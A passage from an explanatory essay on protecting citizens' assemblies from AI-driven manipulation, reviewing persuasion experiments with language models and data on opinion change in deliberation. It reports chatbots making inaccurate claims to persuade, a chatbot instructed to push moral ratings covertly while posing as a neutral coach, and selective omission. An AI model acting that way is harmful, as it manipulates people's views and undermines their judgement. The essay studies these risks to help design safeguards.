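# Designing protected settings for human value reflection in an age of persuasive AI

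## Value reflection, mini-publics and manipulation: the basic ideas

Value reflection means examining one's own values in light of facts, arguments and other people's experience, then keeping or revising them. People do it alone, with friends, in places of worship and at hospital bedsides. Since the early 1970s, researchers and governments have also set up mini-publics where it can happen. In a mini-public, a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, learns about a question and discusses it before giving a judgement. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 such processes have taken place worldwide.

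A mini-public gives its members more time, information and discussion than most people ever get for a hard moral question. It also gives its organisers considerable power over what members hear, how they talk and what goes into the final text. Some of that power can now pass to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can converse, summarise and argue.

### An assembly on assisted dying

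Between December 2022 and April 2023, 184 French citizens chosen by lot spent 27 days in Paris, over nine sessions, considering the end of life. The Prime Minister asked them whether France's existing framework of end-of-life support suited the different situations people face or should be changed. They heard about sixty speakers. According to the final report from CESE, the state advisory council that hosted them, 76% favoured allowing some form of assisted dying and 23% opposed it. Parliament passed an assisted-dying law in July 2026, and it appeared in the official journal on 19 August, according to RTL's *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français* (2026).

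The organisers of the next such assembly could add a chatbot, as organisers in Germany already have on a gentler topic. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a mini-public on democratic participation in a mid-sized German town, the country's first with a purpose-built AI system. Members could question the chatbot at any time, and its database held the material the experts had supplied.

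Someone who wants the assembly to reach a particular answer could first try to influence the wording of the question. The French members adopted 65 proposals on ordinary end-of-life care, many of which might never have come up if the Prime Minister had asked only for a yes or no on euthanasia. The next opportunity is in choosing the members and speakers, and the chatbot offers another. Whoever fills its database decides which documents it can draw on, and whoever writes its instructions can make its answers start with the relief of suffering or with the pressure on disabled patients. A member who asks about Belgium gets one fluent paragraph and can't see what it left out.

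Facilitators, who guide the discussion, can favour a speaker or cut short an objection, and confident members can do much the same to shy ones. The French members drew up nineteen models of access to assisted dying and voted on them. If someone else had written that list, that person could have decided which compromises stood a chance. Between sessions, many members did their own research, met care staff and visited palliative wards. That was probably healthy, but a lobby, or a chatbot on their own phones, could also have influenced them then.

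The public's view of an assembly can be influenced even after it ends. The civic technology company Make.org built a chatbot on the French convention's records to let outsiders ask what it had discussed. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who sat on the convention's governance committee, complained in an interview with Democracy Technologies that the chatbot mostly repeated the experts. The cameras had filmed the plenary sessions, but the citizens did much of their arguing in small groups that nobody had recorded. Make.org had not set out to silence the citizens. Steering, meaning a push on a group's conclusions by whoever runs or summarises the discussion, can happen without false statements or bad motives.

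### Reflective equilibrium, and why change is no proof of harm

The best-known philosophical model of value reflection is reflective equilibrium, a term that John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgements about particular cases and general principles that seem to explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person can revise the principle because the judgement is firm, or revise the judgement because a well-supported principle shows it to be mere habit. The person repeats this until the principles and judgements fit together. In the "wide" version, the person also considers facts and background theories.

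A woman might believe that competent adults should decide for themselves when to die, then picture a healthy man of twenty-five who asks a doctor for lethal drugs after a divorce. If she cannot accept helping him, her principle needs a condition, perhaps a terminal illness. She may also require patients to take the drugs themselves, so that no doctor does the killing. Then she thinks of a dying patient who cannot lift a glass. England's citizens' jury on assisted dying, a smaller mini-public of 30 people that met in 2024, reasoned similarly. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), the research centre that commissioned the jury, explains that its members supported letting doctors administer the drugs partly because requiring self-administration would exclude people too disabled to do it.

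Reflection may have more than one resting point, though. Two people who start with the same judgements but meet the hard cases in a different order may revise their principles differently and reach different but coherent views. Whoever chooses the order of cases in a mini-public may therefore influence the views its participants reach.

This makes protection hard to define. An organiser could survey members' values before and after, but can't count every change as damage, because reflection that could never change anyone's values would be pointless. Chwalisz and colleagues treat openness to changing one's mind as part of self-reflection. Unchanged answers don't show that members were protected either, because a one-sided programme can sustain a view that fair evidence would have weakened.

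The English jury shows the limits of counting opinions before and after deliberation. *Exploring public views on assisted dying in England* (Hopkins, Ingram and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the 28 members who cast the final vote. At the start, 17 agreed with legalisation, 5 disagreed and 6 had no settled view. At the end, 20 agreed, 7 disagreed and 1 was undecided. Some members said they had changed their minds several times, and the organisers did not try to track which evidence had influenced whom. These totals don't show whether a given juror thought the matter through or gave way to an impressive speaker, so a test of protection has to examine how views changed.

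### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense common in AI research, means changing what someone believes or values through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, divide it into rational persuasion, which works openly through reason, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which works covertly by exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make decisions. People who change their minds through rational persuasion understand how and why they did so and can stand by the new view, while people who discover they have been manipulated feel "played".

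That is clear enough at the extremes. Philosophers disagree about what exactly makes manipulation manipulative, and three answers recur.

One answer is that manipulation is deception. The manipulator plants false beliefs, for example by inventing a wave of coerced deaths in a country that legalised assisted dying. This definition is easy to apply but seems too narrow. A relative can manipulate a dying woman by playing on her guilt without telling her anything false, and Jones and Bergen accordingly treat deception as only one type of manipulation.

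Another answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. Examples would be flattery, repetition, and a vote that the organisers call late at night when the doubters are tired. But a warm room and a pleasant voice also influence people without giving them reasons, and hardly anyone would call those manipulation.

On the remaining account, the manipulator exploits a weakness, such as the fear of being a burden or a habit of deferring to doctors, and usually hides this. But it can be hard to tell what counts as a weakness. The English jurors watched five films about people's lived experience. A juror moved by grief or pity may have been vulnerable at that moment, or may have understood something they could not have learned from a table of figures.

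A working definition of manipulation that draws on all of these accounts is influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can assess. This still leaves hard cases, and the most important for an assembly with a chatbot is probably the selective use of true facts. Suppose a member asks what happened in countries that changed the law, and the chatbot replies with only six accurate, well-sourced accounts of patients who felt pressured to die. On the deception account, this is manipulation only if she forms a false belief, for instance about how common such pressure is. On the bypassing account, it does not seem to be manipulation, since she weighs the evidence in front of her rationally. On the exploitation account, it is manipulation, because the answer exploits a known tendency to judge frequency by vivid examples. Jones and Bergen use the selective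 use of facts as their example of where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) avoids the dispute by calling an AI system's statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning that they have all the relevant information and enough time to deliberate. By this definition, the six stories are manipulative if the member would reject the choice they led her to after seeing the rest of the evidence and having a week to think. The definition doesn't depend on whether the chatbot intended anything, which is useful because philosophers disagree about whether such systems have intentions at all.

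Tarsney's standard also covers well-meant distortion, such as hiding a vaccine's side effects so that people will correctly believe vaccines are safe, or exaggerating the health benefits of exercise. He accepts this deliberately, because letting AI systems mislead people for their own good would in practice mean building them to promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators.

Tarsney's test is hard to apply inside a mini-public. An assembly that hears all sides and takes its time is about as close to semi-ideal conditions as anyone gets in practice. If someone has skewed the information there, the members' final view can't be used to detect the skew. People may also disagree about which information is relevant, such as whether a priest's testimony is relevant to a law on dying. And since reflection can end in more than one place, a member might sincerely endorse either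 of two opposite conclusions, depending on how the reflection proceeds. The test therefore seems better at judging single statements against a fuller inquiry than at judging the inquiry itself, and researchers who try to measure manipulation need something to compare against.

### The forms of mini-public

Mini-publics differ in size, length and what they produce. The usual ranges below come from Grönlund and Setälä, in *Deliberative mini-publics*.

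| Form | Members | Length | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 12–26 | 2–5 days | Recommendations, summaries of arguments |
| Planning cell | About 25 per cell, often many cells in parallel | 2–7 days | One report collating the cells' findings |
| Consensus conference | 10–25 | 7–8 days | A collective position |
| Citizens' assembly | 50–160 | 20–30 days, over a series of weekends | Policy recommendations |
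| Deliberative Poll | 100 to over 1,000 | 2–3 days | Combined results of individual surveys |

Actual mini-publics do not always match the table. The French convention, with 184 members, was larger than a typical assembly, and the English jury spread 24 hours of deliberation over eight weeks.

The last column matters most for steering. Members of a Deliberative Poll answer a survey privately before and after briefing and small-group discussion, and never have to agree. Its designers chose this format because they worried about group pressure. Juries and consensus conferences try to agree on a written statement, which gives the public reasons as well as percentages. But Grönlund and Setälä warn that writing a statement together can expose members to group pressure and undue influence from moderators. Assemblies normally vote in public on their recommendations.

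All these forms select members by lot, a method called sortition. The draw is usually stratified so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. This resemblance is essential to a Deliberative Poll, because the result is meant to represent what the public would think if it had the same chance to learn and talk. Smaller bodies cannot claim to be statistically representative, so they aim for a range of backgrounds and viewpoints. Thierry Beaudet, then the president of CESE, told the Assemblée nationale that the French draw sought to reflect the diversity of society and not to be statistically representative of it. A lottery also makes it harder for an interested party to fill the group with its supporters.

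Random selection determines only who is invited, however. In England the recruiters wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 147 people came forward, about 2%. An algorithm then picked 34 of them to match targets for demographics and existing attitudes to assisted dying, and 30 took part. The campaign group Right To Life UK called the jurors a highly partisan selection and objected that the funder supports assisted suicide (*Assisted suicide 'Citizens' Jury' funded by major donor*). The charge of partisanship looks weak on the attitude the recruiters measured, since 61% of the jurors who cast the final vote had begun in favour of legalisation, against 69% of the public in the survey used to set the targets. Matching on that attitude does not rule out unmeasured differences between people who answer such letters and people who don't. Hopkins and colleagues state that the funder had no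 say in the jury's design, delivery or outputs.

### The working parts

Mini-publics have much the same parts whatever their form. The English jury is a convenient example because its organisers documented those parts fully.

A mini-public begins with recruitment and a remit, which sets out the question and the limits on what members may recommend. The English jury's remit asked whether the law should change, what the most important reasons were on each side, and what the jury would recommend if the law stayed the same. A juror who opposed legalisation could therefore contribute throughout.

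For information, the jurors received 20 presentations, nine fact sheets and five briefing papers from campaign groups, as well as the films. They knew in advance whether each speaker was an "informant", who would describe the range of views, or an "advocate". Advocates always appeared in pairs, one for changing the law and one against. A group of specialists with differing opinions advised on the choice of speakers and the balance of the material. Two academic lawyers, the "Jury Friends", helped the jurors question what they had heard.

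Facilitation and discussion are hard to separate in practice. Professional facilitators from the research agency Hopkins Van Mil ran the small groups and the full sessions, and the commissioning body did not facilitate. The jurors wrote their own one-page statement, while the agency wrote the long report from more than 80 hours of recordings, without AI text analysis.

Separation from outside pressure was the weakest part of the design. Most sessions took place online, so the organisers could not control what the jurors read at home or who sat beside them. Far more ambitious versions of the same idea include proposals to decouple deliberation from competition and to hold a "long reflection" for humanity as a whole.

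Finally, checks let outsiders see whether the other parts worked. An independent evaluator silently observed every session of the English jury, interviewed members and witnesses, and passed on criticism while there was still time to act on it. The organisers also published the evidence pack. In France, a panel of guarantors wrote a separate report on the quality of the deliberation, and CESE made it public.

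AI can be used at several of these points, to inform members, facilitate their discussion or write up the result. Chwalisz and colleagues ask whether each use exercises people's own capacities or replaces them. A program that prompts members to spell out their values and notice tensions between them may help them reflect, but one that infers a member's position from her age and postcode replaces her own reflection and may get that position wrong.

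Evidence from live groups is still scarce. Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby (2026), in *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action*, ran two three-hour mini-publics a week apart in Kirklees, in the north of England. A community centre recruited the members, without a lottery. The first group, of 14 people, had no AI system. The second, of 15, could question a chatbot loaded with scientific and local policy documents, and facilitators typed in the questions and read out the answers. Three raters who did not know which group had written each proposal scored the chatbot group's proposals about 37% higher on average. The chatbot slowed the discussion, so that group produced fewer proposals, 18 compared with 24. The study cannot show how much of the gain in scores came from the chatbot, because it had only one group per condition and the facilitators had a week's more practice by the second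 session.

Two smaller observations from Kirklees are more directly relevant to manipulation. Some members of the chatbot group rated their own knowledge of climate change lower at the end than at the start, and the researchers suspect that such a tool may lead people to discount their lived experience. When one member asked how climate change affected their neighbourhood, Ravensthorpe, the facilitator read aloud a chatbot answer that described it as a suburb and, a few sentences later, as a rural area. These members could catch the mistake because they lived there, but most members of an assembly could not catch a similar one about palliative sedation or the law in Belgium.

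## How conversational AI changes political and moral views

An assembly member who cannot catch a chatbot's mistake about palliative sedation may also fail to notice how much the chatbot has changed her views. Since 2025, researchers have measured such changes in experiments with tens of thousands of people. Most of these experiments use a similar design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchange text messages with an LLM for around ten minutes and then rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' final ratings.

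### Facts as the main lever

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had 19 LLMs argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could stop after two turns and still be paid. Across all conditions, a conversation moved people's views by an average of 9.4 points.

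In the British study, a conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two American studies. The three-point difference may have shown up in the British study because its sample was very large.

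Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times more computing power in a model's basic training adds about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Post-training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after basic training, can add more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI had post-trained in different ways, were 3.5 points apart. For their own post-training, the researchers built a second model to predict how much each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. They generated at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that freely available models achieved without it. It also made a small model with eight billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a lobby could try to influence an assembly without a leading laboratory's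 help.

The researchers also varied the instructions. Telling the model to be as persuasive as it could produced a shift of 8.3 points, while telling it to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own moral values. Personalisation, which people often fear most, added less than half a point on average.

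The model made more checkable claims in the more persuasive conditions. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) acknowledges that the effect in ordinary life may depend on whether people will sit through long political conversations. This limit offers little reassurance to the organiser of an assembly, because its members have already agreed to spend their weekends in such conversations.

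### The cost in accuracy

Using software they validated against professional fact-checkers, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Claims were less accurate when the models were more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers estimate that combining the most effective model, prompt and training would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they initially disagreed. Such a system would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

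The falsehoods do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, suggests that the falsehoods arise because a model under pressure to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

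If that is right, an organiser could remove every false claim from a chatbot and it would still keep most of its persuasive power. Much of the remaining persuasion would count as fair argument under accounts that identify manipulation by deception or bypassed reason. The DeliberationBench study examines the separate question of whether the resulting shift in views resembles the one that fair deliberation would produce.

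### Three elections

Candidates are a harder test of persuasion than policies because many voters have already made up their minds about them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The experiments took place before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

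In a US study of more than 2,300 participants, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Cornell University, 2026). Waldron reports that likely Harris voters moved 1.51 points towards Trump, while Czarnek herself gives 2.3 points in *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* (Science in Poland). By either figure, the effects were modest, but several times larger than researchers usually find for political advertisements.

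In Canada and Poland, participants moved about five points towards the candidate their chatbot favoured. The effect was about ten points when measured as the final gap between people whose chatbots favoured rival candidates.

Lin and colleagues then told some of the chatbots to avoid facts, evidence and reasoned argument. The gap fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Polish supporters of Karol Nawrocki who talked to a pro-Nawrocki chatbot with this instruction even moved 3.3 points towards his opponent. Because the instruction ruled out both facts and reasoning, the experiment can't separate their effects, but it suggests that charm wasn't the main source of the persuasion.

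The chatbots often made inaccurate claims. One defended Trump's education policy with the story of Diana Reyes from Las Vegas, whose son had used a voucher to attend a private school, and the fact-checking model gave the passage 20 out of 100. In all three countries, the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those for their rivals. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), point out that this happened "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". If an assembly assigned a chatbot to each side and gave both the same instructions, one could therefore still be less reliable than the other.

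### Newer models against skilled people

The models in those studies are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI.

The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.6 further than the tournament's best performers and 5.9 further than the canvassers. No individual human persuader in the first two studies scored above the AI average.

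To try to close the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place at any moment in their old conversations. The debaters learned to make more claims, but the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

Limiting the AI to human length and speed worked better. The debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. Under the limit, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because the limit changed length, pace and the number of claims together, the experiment can't separate their effects. But it gives the information account experimental support that correlations alone could not provide.

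Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims.

### How long the change lasts

| Experiments | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (GPT-4o) | 1 month | 36–42% |
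| Lin and colleagues (United States) | Over a month | About a third by the main method; 26%, not statistically significant, in a direct comparison of groups |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |

Whether the American effect lasted a month depends on the method of analysis. Lin and colleagues' main method tests whether the people who moved most during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point a month later. This makes good use of a small sample, but someone who was already changing her mind for other reasons could also appear lastingly persuaded. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids that problem, but by that measure the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers attribute this to low statistical power, which is plausible because the effect had faded and 16% of participants had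 not come back.

Newer, firmer figures come from the 2026 team, which contacted participants again in September of that year. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the team could not distinguish from zero. A small part of the AI's effect had therefore lasted most of a year. For an assembly, the fading may come too late, because a temporary shift can still decide a vote held the same weekend.

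### Moral judgements

An assembly on assisted dying examines moral convictions as well as policy, and there is much less evidence on how chatbots affect those convictions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. Each participant read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to shift the rating, while for the other four it talked about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

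The persuasive chatbot had instructions to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach", to use questions and comparisons, and never to reveal which way it was pushing. An AI facilitator could steer a group in much the same way.

The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 26 people who had both kinds of scene and returned two weeks later, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where the chatbot argued for strictness, and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings of the control scenes stayed at about 5.4. Participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed little and inconsistently.

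The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which is a problem because repeated ratings tend to move there anyway (regression to the mean). A person who gives a scene an 8 may have been irritable that morning or misread it, and her next rating is likely to be less extreme whether or not anyone argues with her. The flat average for the control scenes doesn't rule this out, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones cancel out.

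Teng and colleagues answered this by splitting the control scenes into those participants first rated above 5 and those they first rated below it. Over the few minutes between the first two ratings, neither set of control ratings changed reliably, while both sets of persuaded ratings did. The difference was clear for strictness and only just significant for leniency. This is reasonable evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect.

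Their evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings also fell, as regression to the mean would predict, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered held steady. The researchers take this steadiness as a sign of lasting persuasion, but the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. Their check treats the two intervals separately, whereas a test of persistence would follow both sets of ratings from the first measurement to the last.

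The paper's effect sizes also need correcting. Cohen's d divides the average change by its standard deviation, which measures how much the change varies between people. Teng and colleagues report a d of only 0.181 for the chatbot's overall effect straight after the conversation, but 0.735 for leniency and 1.576 for strictness. These figures appear to be the standard deviations themselves, and treating them that way closely reproduces the paper's p-values for the two directions. The true values of d would then be about 0.5 overall, 0.5 for leniency and 0.8 for strictness, which removes most of the odd gap between the overall effect and the effects in each direction. The correction also weakens the claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks, because the corrected d for strictness fell to about 0.65 and d for leniency barely changed, while people's ratings became more scattered.

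No participant had a balanced conversation about any of the scenes, so the effect of covert pressure cannot be separated from that of reflection alone. Someone who condemned the manager harshly might have softened after spending five minutes considering his position, even with no push. Participants also rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers conclude from this that they were unaware of the influence, but the ratings are indirect evidence at best.

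### Four weeks of conversation

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. Their project, Talk2AI, followed 770 Italians through four weekly conversations of ten turns each. Each participant discussed one topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) with the same LLM, one of four, in all four conversations. After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they still were of their original arguments and how much the exchange had changed their opinion.

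Convictions were stable. Highly convinced people rarely became less so, and answers typically moved about ten points from one week to the next. People varied widely in how much influence they reported. The measured features of participants and their conversations explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change, and accounting for each participant's general level of reported change raised this to 55%. Trust in LLMs was the strongest predictor.

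This conflicts with the other experiments less than the title suggests. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the baseline already includes any change from that conversation. The study had no control group, and its published description mentions no instruction to persuade. The interface also encouraged resistance by offering ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" in the opening rounds.

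Self-reports of opinion change can also mislead, because people who trust chatbots may readily credit one with changing their minds, while people who distrust them may move several points without noticing. Carrillo and colleagues treat answers about opinion change as showing whether people felt influenced, not as a direct measure of lasting change. Talk2AI is therefore good evidence that strong convictions do not shift a little further each week and that people differ in how influenced they feel, but it gives little support to the idea that only some people can be persuaded. The randomised experiments suggest otherwise. In the 2026 tests against human persuaders, the AI had a significant advantage in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined.

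### Bias nobody asked for, and whether warnings help

In most of these experiments, the model had instructions to persuade. A chatbot can also push people without such instructions, as the uneven accuracy of the election chatbots suggests. Writing assistants, which suggest words while a person composes a text, can do so too. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Science Advances* by Williams-Ceci and co-workers, who found that biased assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues even after an explicit warning about the bias. Perhaps a warning helps less here because users have no opponent to argue with. They may come to see the suggestions in their text as their own thoughts. Assembly members who draft their recommendations with such a tool would face the same risk.

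Warnings do not seem to reduce persuasion much in conversation either, at least when they only disclose that an AI is talking. Participants in the election experiments knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them, and their views still shifted. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labeling messages "AI-generated" did not make them less persuasive.

A warning about political bias may be different. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, published in *PNAS Nexus*, describes an experiment in which people discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT for three rounds. Those who perceived the model as politically biased were harder to persuade. But ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus view of academic economists, and the researchers had told it not to invent evidence, so the warning made people more resistant to arguments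 that were probably sound. It gave them a reason to discount whatever the model said, but such a warning doesn't help people identify a false claim among many.

### The routes a protected setting has to close

The best-supported explanation for chatbots' persuasiveness is the number of claims they make, which an organiser can limit by capping the length and speed of their answers. The Kirklees facilitators did something like this unintentionally when they read the chatbot's answers aloud. But even the slowed-down AI in the 2026 experiments was as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved people 9.7 points, so a capped chatbot still shouldn't argue for one side unopposed. The English jury's rule that advocates appear in pairs should apply to software too. Withholding members' personal details from the chatbot is sensible for privacy, but the small effect of personalisation suggests that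 it would do little to reduce persuasion.

Omission is harder to stop. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, told Waldron that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A fact-checker would pass all six true stories about patients who felt pressured to die. None of these experiments varied what the chatbot left out while holding the rest constant, so nobody knows how much of the measured effect comes from selection. The sensible precaution is to have people who disagree about the question check the chatbot's answers for omissions, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

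Trust matters because members will probably assume the official chatbot is neutral, as the participants in Hong Kong had good reason to. The evidence that trust makes people easier to persuade is only correlational. There is stronger evidence that people barely notice false claims, so an organiser cannot rely on members to catch them. The people who choose the model, write its instructions and fill its database need to do the checking earlier, and outsiders need to be able to see that work.

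Repetition is the route that researchers understand least. Members of an assembly as long as the French one could consult a chatbot every evening between sessions. Talk2AI found no steady shift in participants' ratings over four weeks, but it collected no ratings before the first conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future work, because fresh exposure might renew an effect that would otherwise fade. A break from the chatbot before the final vote might let some of the shift wear off, but the length needed is unknown because none of the political experiments measured opinions again less than a month after the conversation.

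## How opinions move when citizens deliberate

An organiser who wants to judge whether a chatbot has distorted an assembly's views needs to know how far views move in a mini-public without one. Sometimes they move a long way. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a weekend in 2019 when Republican support for admitting fewer refugees to the United States fell from 65% to 34%. On a 100-point scale, the Republicans' average rating fell by 23 points, whereas a chatbot conversation in the large British study moved people by about 9. The weekend produced the larger change even though its organisers were trying to be balanced and the chatbots were trying to persuade. The size of a change therefore can't show whether it came from reflection or manipulation, and researchers also look at its pattern.

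### Three kinds of change

Suppose five members of an assembly rate a proposal to legalise assisted dying from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), then rate it again after deliberating. The table shows three possible results.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | David | Emma | Average | Variance | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 10 | |
| After: all move up | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
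| After: all move inwards | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| After: members change places | 5 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The average shows whether the group as a whole moved. The variance shows how spread out its members are. It is the sum of their squared distances from the average, divided by one less than the number of people. Kendall's τ (tau) shows whether members kept their order. For five people, who make ten pairs, τ is the number of pairs that stayed in the same order minus the number that reversed, divided by ten.

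In the bottom row, five pairs keep their order and five reverse, so τ is zero. All five people changed their opinions, by four points on average. Ben went from opposing the proposal to strongly supporting it, and Carla went from undecided to firmly against it. But the group's average opinion and the variance stayed the same, so a newspaper that looked only at those would report that deliberation had no effect.

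Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reordering "opinion mixing". They argue that it suggests individuals reconsidered the question for themselves, whereas conformity may be the cause when everyone moves in parallel. That is plausible, but people also change places when they answer carelessly or when a discussion has merely confused them. The measure needs a comparison group that answered the same questions twice without deliberating.

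### America in One Room

The 2019 weekend was a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from its national panel and brought them to Dallas. They discussed the issues in groups of about 13 with trained moderators and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the weekend, they confidentially rated 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. NORC also recruited a comparison group of 844 people, who answered essentially the same questionnaire without being briefed or joining the discussions.

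Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each, at least 15% of Democrats and at least 15% of Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale, and most members of each party leaned toward their party's end. After the weekend, the two parties' averages were closer on 22 of the 26. The researchers report that the change on 20 of them was significant relative to the comparison group, whose views had hardly moved.

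The parties did not always move toward a compromise. Republican support for letting people stay if they had come to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%, so most Republicans now agreed with the Democrats. Republican opposition to a $15 minimum wage grew from 63% to 71%, and the parties came closer only because Democratic support fell from 82% to 59%. The gap on the Green New Deal widened slightly. Members of each party also felt warmer toward the other, rating it 13 or 14 points higher on a 100-point "thermometer", while the comparison group's ratings stayed the same.

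Participants who started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Some of this shift is expected, because someone at 10 can only stay there or come down. But the result held on every proposal when the researchers measured these participants against the comparison group, so the limits of the scale do not explain all of it.

People who will spend a long weekend discussing politics in Dallas may differ from people who will only fill in a questionnaire. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) compared the two groups' survey answers. The groups started with nearly the same opinion of people who disagreed with them, and did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. These results are reassuring, but the groups may still have differed in ways the surveys didn't measure.

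The direction of the changes is harder to interpret. On immigration, opinion moved markedly towards sympathy with migrants and refugees, although the researchers say they made every effort to balance the briefing and the panels. On the economy, participants moved to the right. They may have heard good arguments that were new to them, or some of the material may have unintentionally leaned one way. Either would produce the same before-and-after figures. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. But people in the chatbot experiments were poor at noticing false claims, and people may be no better at noticing a moderator's nudges.

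### How much reordering deliberation adds

Goyal and colleagues looked for reordering in two online Deliberative Polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. The 2022 poll was about bullying in virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and 6,101 controls. The 2023 poll was about generative AI and had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls.

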